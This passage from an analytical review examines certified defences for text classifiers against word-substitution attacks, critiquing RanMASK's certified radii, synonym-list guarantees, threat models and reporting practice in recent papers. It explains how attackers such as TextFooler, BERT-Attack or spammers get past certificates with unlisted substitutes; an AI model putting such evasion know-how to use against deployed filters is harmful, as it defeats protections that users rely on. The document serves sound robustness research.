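Several of the reported medians are higher than the theorem permits. If RanMASK hides 40% of the words, each word is visible in about 60% of the copies. An attacker who changes that word can affect a majority of the votes, so no text can have a radius of 1. The certification procedure that Zeng and colleagues print may explain this, because it raises d one step at a time until the condition fails, then returns the value that failed instead of the last one that passed. If their program did the same, every published radius is one too high, and the correct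 medians are 4 on AG News and 1 on SST-2.

Setting β to 1 would lower the radii again. A 43-word news item with a radius of 4 under the approximation would usually have a radius of 3. A 20-word SST-2 sentence with a radius of 1 might stay at 1 or drop to 0.

The same limit applies to RanMASK's results under attack on SST-2, IMDB and SNLI, where it hid only 15% to 30% of the words, too few for the theorem to guarantee the answer against even one replaced word. The theorem also doesn't apply to the variant that hides improbable words more often, because the attacker's words then influence which positions the program hides.

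Real attacks often change more words than RanMASK can certify. In the tests by Li and colleagues on AG News, TextFooler changed roughly nine words per item and BERT-Attack seven. RanMASK's median radius is 5 as published and perhaps 3 after both corrections. But the attack figures are averages, and some attacks succeed by changing a single word. Even a radius of 1 would rule out those attacks on the texts that have it.

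The maximum radius depends mainly on the share of words hidden rather than the length of the text. With 90% hidden, it is six words for both a 43-word news item and a 255-word review. Covering the 13 or so words that TextFooler changes in an IMDB review would require hiding about 95% of the review and getting an almost unanimous vote on what remains.

### Why neither kind of set contains the other

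A fixed list lets an attacker change every position but restricts the words. RanMASK lets the attacker use any word but restricts the number of positions. Each set therefore contains texts that the other lacks:

| Changes to a 40-word text | Fixed list | Any word, up to five positions |
|---|---|---|
| One listed synonym | covered | covered |
| One unlisted substitute | not covered | covered |
| Twelve listed synonyms | covered | not covered |
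| Eleven listed synonyms and one unlisted substitute | not covered | not covered |

A defender can't tell which set offers more protection by counting variants. Suppose that 20 of the 40 words have eight listed synonyms each and the vocabulary contains 50,000 words. The fixed list then allows 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, variants, while allowing any word at up to five positions gives about 2 × 10²⁹. But only about 530 million texts are in both sets, so the larger set contains fewer than one in 20 billion of the smaller set's variants. Most of the larger set is also nonsense that no attacker would send.

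Certified accuracies for the two kinds of set therefore measure different things. A classifier with 80% on a synonym list is not necessarily more robust than one with 50% at a radius of 5. A classifier with both certificates for a text would be safe against either kind of change, but not against the mixture in the last row of the table.

### "Good" to "bad"

An any-word guarantee also covers substitutes that ought to change the label. The 2023 version of RanMASK's theorem requires the altered text to be similar enough in meaning to the original, but the proof never uses this condition. So if the classifier labels "The food was good" positive with a radius of 1, it must also label "The food was fine" and "The food was bad" positive.

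This conflict arises with any classifier. Suppose two texts of the same length deserve opposite labels and differ in r positions. If a classifier labels both correctly, their radii can add up to at most r − 1. Otherwise some text would lie within both radii, and the classifier would have to give it two labels. For "The food was good" and "The food was bad", r is 1, so both radii must be 0. If two reviews with opposite labels differ in three words, their radii can add up to at most 2.

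The same conflict arises with masking. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a text whose only positive word is "love". The vote gives the correct label if "love" is visible in more than half of the copies, but a radius of 1 requires every word to be visible in fewer than half. No masking rate can therefore give both a correct label and a certificate to a text whose label depends on a single word.

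Test sets can hide this drawback. SST-2 consists of real sentences and rarely includes the same sentence with its key word reversed. If a classifier is certified at radius 1 on a sentence because it ignores the difference between "good" and "bad", the certificate counts towards its certified accuracy, while its mistake on the reversed sentence usually goes uncounted. High certified accuracy for arbitrary words in sentiment tasks may therefore partly reflect insensitivity to words that change the sentiment.

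Topic classification suffers less, because changing one word of a news item rarely changes the correct topic. This helps explain why RanMASK's radii are larger on AG News than on SST-2, although the greater length of news items may also contribute.

Keeping the limit on positions but forbidding antonyms such as "bad" would not change the radius RanMASK calculates, because its proof assumes that every affected copy changes its vote, whichever word the attacker uses. For the exclusion to increase the radius, the proof would have to take into account which replacements are possible, and the defender would again need some description of the allowed words.

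## What a guarantee over a fixed list can claim

A certified accuracy of 74.2% on film reviews can be read as a security claim or as a specification. As a security claim, it means that an attacker who tries to change the label of a certified review will fail. As a specification, it means only that the classifier treats the listed words alike in those reviews. A developer may also use certified training in the hope that it makes a classifier more robust in general, but would then have to measure that benefit with another test.

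### An attacker who brings other synonyms

Zeng et al. and Li, Xu et al. both object that certified defences assume unrealistic knowledge of the attacker. The proof holds only for the synonyms on the defender's list, and they assume that a defender cannot limit which synonyms an attacker uses. They conclude that a certificate gives no assurance against a real attacker.

The premise about attackers is true, but it also counts against limits that these critics accept. Nobody can limit how many words an attacker changes, yet RanMASK's guarantee assumes a maximum number of changes. Li, Xu and colleagues also cap the share of changed words in their benchmark, explaining that most attacks have no such cap and sometimes change every word in a sentence, which they consider too difficult for a defence to resist. Every useful certificate has to assume some limit, so a limit should be judged by whether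 the attacker has a reason to respect it. An attacker who wants a text to keep its meaning has a reason to change few words, but no reason to choose substitutes from the defender's synonym table.

It is also true that the proof does not cover unlisted words, apart from a few that a certificate covers by accident. The objection therefore refutes the general security claim, but not the narrower claim that an attacker who uses only listed synonyms will fail. The value of that narrower guarantee depends on how much harder it is to attack with other words, and BERT-Attack did so quickly against undefended classifiers.

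A guarantee over a fixed list still works as a specification, even if attacks use words outside the list. If a company wants the same label whether a customer writes "film" or "movie", there is no attacker to worry about, and the proof covers exactly the words the company cares about. Certified training could also still be useful as an aid, but only experiments can show whether it helps.

### "Necessary (but not sufficient)"

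Jia and colleagues end their paper by calling this type of robustness a "necessary (but not sufficient)" property of models that truly understand language.

A guarantee of robustness over a fixed list isn't sufficient to show that a program understands text. A program that labels every text positive never changes its answer, so it is robust for any list. On a test set with equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews, it would have a certified accuracy of 50%.

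Calling a guarantee over a fixed list necessary is convincing when the swap is harmless, because a network that changes its label after such a swap has a defect even if no one attacks it. For example, the ordinary network of Jia and colleagues labelled a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it as positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

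But the claim holds for a text x only if every text in B(x) deserves the same label as x. Otherwise, a reader who labelled every variant correctly would change the answer and fail the test. If just one of a word's eight substitutes reverses the label, it does so in a ninth of all variants.

The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues showed that film reviews tolerate such errors fairly well. Sentence pairs are more sensitive to them. Jia and colleagues also trained classifiers on SNLI and allowed changes only to the second sentence of each pair. Their simplest network reached 72.7% certified accuracy, compared with 2.3% after ordinary training.

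"The family is eating dinner" entails "People are eating dinner". If a list allows "breakfast" for "dinner", two words that some counter-fitted vectors place too close together, a classifier can be certified on this pair only if it wrongly predicts that the first sentence also entails "People are eating breakfast".

People could check the list for such errors. In the vocabulary that Jia and colleagues used, 25,611 words have neighbours, with at most eight each, so the list has at most 204,888 entries. At ten seconds per entry, one person could read them all in about 570 hours. That reader would catch the substitution of "breakfast" for "dinner", but not swaps that are right in some sentences and wrong in others.

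### The comparison with pixels

Jia and colleagues compare word substitution to a standard attack on image classifiers, in which every pixel may change by a small amount. In both attacks, all the pixels or words may change at once, each within its own limits, which is why interval bounds work for either one.

A "small" change is harder to define for text than for images. A pixel's brightness is a number, so a limit of 0.01 means the same for every pixel, and a researcher can raise it gradually and measure how accuracy falls. Words have no agreed scale, so which neighbours are "within a distance of 0.5" depends on the word vectors the defender chose.

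People also perceive changes to images and text differently. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, notes that people can rarely see small pixel changes, so these do not affect human judgement, whereas an attacker on text must avoid altering the correct answer. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) adds that people notice a changed word or character more easily. The small size of a pixel change is therefore some evidence that the label should stay the same, but a defender who lists a synonym has to establish separately that the substitution preserves the label.

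According to *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), researchers use proxies for human perception because human checks are slow and expensive, and these proxies range from counts of changed words to estimates of the change in meaning. Raina and colleagues write the general form as G(x, x′) ≤ ε, where G is the chosen proxy and ε is the limit. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that researchers had examined surprisingly few of these limits.

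Even for images, the usual distance measures are a poor guide to how different two pictures look. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but usually counts as a large change. Two pictures at the same distance from an original can also look very different from each other.

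Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defence against changes it wasn't designed to resist. It was the best available for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and was built to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They changed only the background, by any amount, and left the digit readable. The defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle fooled it after a median of six attempts. These changes are like word substitutes that aren't on a defence's synonym list.

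Gilmer and colleagues report that early researchers studied small pixel changes as a toy problem and hoped the solutions would generalise. The most successful methods instead trained directly for robustness to those changes, and this robustness did not seem to extend to other kinds of attack. Certified training on a synonym list also optimises its own measure directly, so it may be of limited help against substitutes outside the list. In Yoo and Qi's experiment, which used uncertified classifiers, resistance carried over only weakly to substitutes generated by BERT.

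Gilmer and colleagues suggest reserving some types of change for testing. For text, a developer could train on counter-fitted neighbours, then test with WordNet synonyms, paraphrases and substitutes generated by BERT. The results would measure how much the training helps, regardless of the certified accuracy.

### Whether the rules describe real attackers

Gilmer and colleagues mainly object that well over fifty papers, often citing security as the reason, studied attackers who receive a random input and may change it only slightly. Real attackers usually have more freedom. Some must preserve the content of a particular item, some need only an input that looks genuine, and others can send anything that carries their message or malicious code. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real case in which an attacker had to make undetectable changes; for example, someone who wants self-driving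 cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

A synonym list best fits an attacker who has to preserve the content of one particular text. Even then the fit is loose, because the attacker may also rephrase, cut or add sentences.

Some attackers can succeed without altering any text, by submitting ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the "test set attack". Certified training can make it easier. Jia and colleagues' convolutional network mislabels 19% of unaltered reviews after certified training, compared with 11% after ordinary training. An attacker with a supply of reviews would therefore need about five attempts on average instead of nine.

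Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagreed with part of this argument in a separate passage. He thought it more important whether attackers can easily find and repeat an error than how many errors exist. He also wanted designers to weigh accuracy with and without an attacker according to how often attackers appear. For the same network, certified training costs 8 points of accuracy on unaltered reviews and gains 67.1 points under the genetic attack. If all errors are equally costly, it pays only when the share of attacked texts exceeds

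cost / (cost + gain) = 8 / (8 + 67.1) ≈ 11%

That gain is against attackers who use listed synonyms. If the gain against attackers who choose their own words were only 5 points (an invented figure), more than 61% of all texts would have to be attacks. A defender cannot tell from certified accuracy which of these cases applies.

### A spam filter

Spam filters face real attackers, and Jia and colleagues mention them as an early subject of provable defences. A spammer's message has to deliver an offer and a link, but it doesn't have to be synonymous with an earlier message. Gilmer and colleagues point out that there may be no earlier message, because spammers can write each one from scratch.

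Suppose a filter catches the message "Cheap watches, order today", followed by a link, and each of the four words has two listed synonyms. A certificate guarantees that the filter will catch all 81 versions made by keeping each word or replacing it with a listed synonym. It doesn't cover a message that uses the spelling "w4tches", adds a paragraph from a newspaper or puts the offer in a picture. It also doesn't cover "Your neighbour already has one" with the same link, which might work just as well for the spammer.

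A certificate can even help a spammer. If the filter classifies a spam message as genuine and that wrong answer is certified, every variant the list allows will also get through, so blocking the exact text would achieve little. Certified accuracy doesn't count such messages because it includes only correct answers.

A list would be more useful if it reflected the substitutes spammers use. Gilmer and colleagues praise work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who identified deliberate misspellings as a common trick and designed a filter to withstand them. A defender could collect substitutes from captured spam and extend the list as new ones appear. Gilmer and colleagues argue that defenders have a significant advantage when they can respond to an existing attack. A defender who fixes a list of word-vector neighbours in advance gives up that advantage and has no evidence that spammers will choose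 those words.

The loss of accuracy on ordinary text matters too. Losing an important email does more harm than letting one advertisement through, so a filter that makes more mistakes on genuine mail may be worse overall even if it resists some attacks.

### What to report beside certified accuracy

To judge a specification, a reader needs the list itself, preferably as a file, along with the vectors, limits and filters that produced it. A short description can leave out important details, such as the scale of the vectors. Doubling the length of every vector doubles all the distances, so a limit of 0.5 would then admit fewer synonyms.

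A paper should also give the share of words in its test texts that have no substitutes. The share of the vocabulary without substitutes can't replace this figure. If 300 of 1,000 test sentences have no replaceable words and the classifier labels 270 of them correctly, then with interval bounds those sentences add 27 percentage points to certified accuracy, whether or not the classifier resists word swaps. Readers could label a sample of variants from B(x) to test whether the specification is sensible.

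To support a security claim, a paper should report the certified classifier's accuracy under attacks that aren't restricted to the list. At least one of these attacks should use a masked language model. Separate results for certified texts would show how often an attack succeeds despite a certificate. The paper should also report accuracy on unaltered texts, because some attackers just wait for the classifier to misclassify one.

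Researchers should also state the limits on the attack, as Li, Xu and colleagues do in their benchmark. They explain that they chose 50 candidates per word because accuracy fell as they allowed more, but hardly fell further beyond 50.

The two growth-bound papers of 2025 and 2026 give less of this information than the 2019 paper that started this line of work:

| What the paper reports | Jia and colleagues, 2019 | Bouri and Saoud, 2025 | Bouri and colleagues, 2026 |
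|---|---|---|---|
| Share of texts with a proof for the whole list | yes | no | no |
| How the list was built | yes | partly | partly |
| Words without substitutes | share of the vocabulary | not in the main text | not in the main text |
| Attacks with other dictionaries | no | WordNet, HowNet | WordNet, HowNet |
| Attack with a masked language model | no | no | no |

It is unclear which list the two growth-bound papers used. Both cite Jia and colleagues for their limits but say the neighbours come from "the GloVe embedding space", whereas Jia and colleagues took theirs from counter-fitted vectors. If the later papers used ordinary GloVe vectors, their lists probably contain more antonyms. It is also unclear whether the limit of eight neighbours applied to the attacks. If it did, the dictionary attacks would not have ignored the list.

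Readers of *CluCERT* need to know how many of the original words the program keeps in its random copies, because the paper does not use its synonyms to limit the attacker.

The attack results in the growth-bound papers also appear to show what Gilmer and colleagues call "hardness inversion", where a defence seems to do better against a stronger attacker, which suggests that the attack missed something. Bouri and colleagues describe PSO as stronger than PWWS because it searches for combinations of words, yet their defended networks do better against PSO in all four comparisons. On IMDB, the convolutional network kept 92.3% under PSO and 80.3% under PWWS. The two attacks use different dictionaries, so this doesn't prove that the PSO search was too weak, but it is a reason to run a better one.

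Comparisons between papers can go wrong too. Bouri and Saoud list SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB as 9.5%, while Li, Xu and colleagues measured 39.5%. Most of the figures for other older defences in Bouri and Saoud's table are within half a point of those in Li, Xu and colleagues' benchmark, so the 9.5% could be a copying error or the result of a different experiment.
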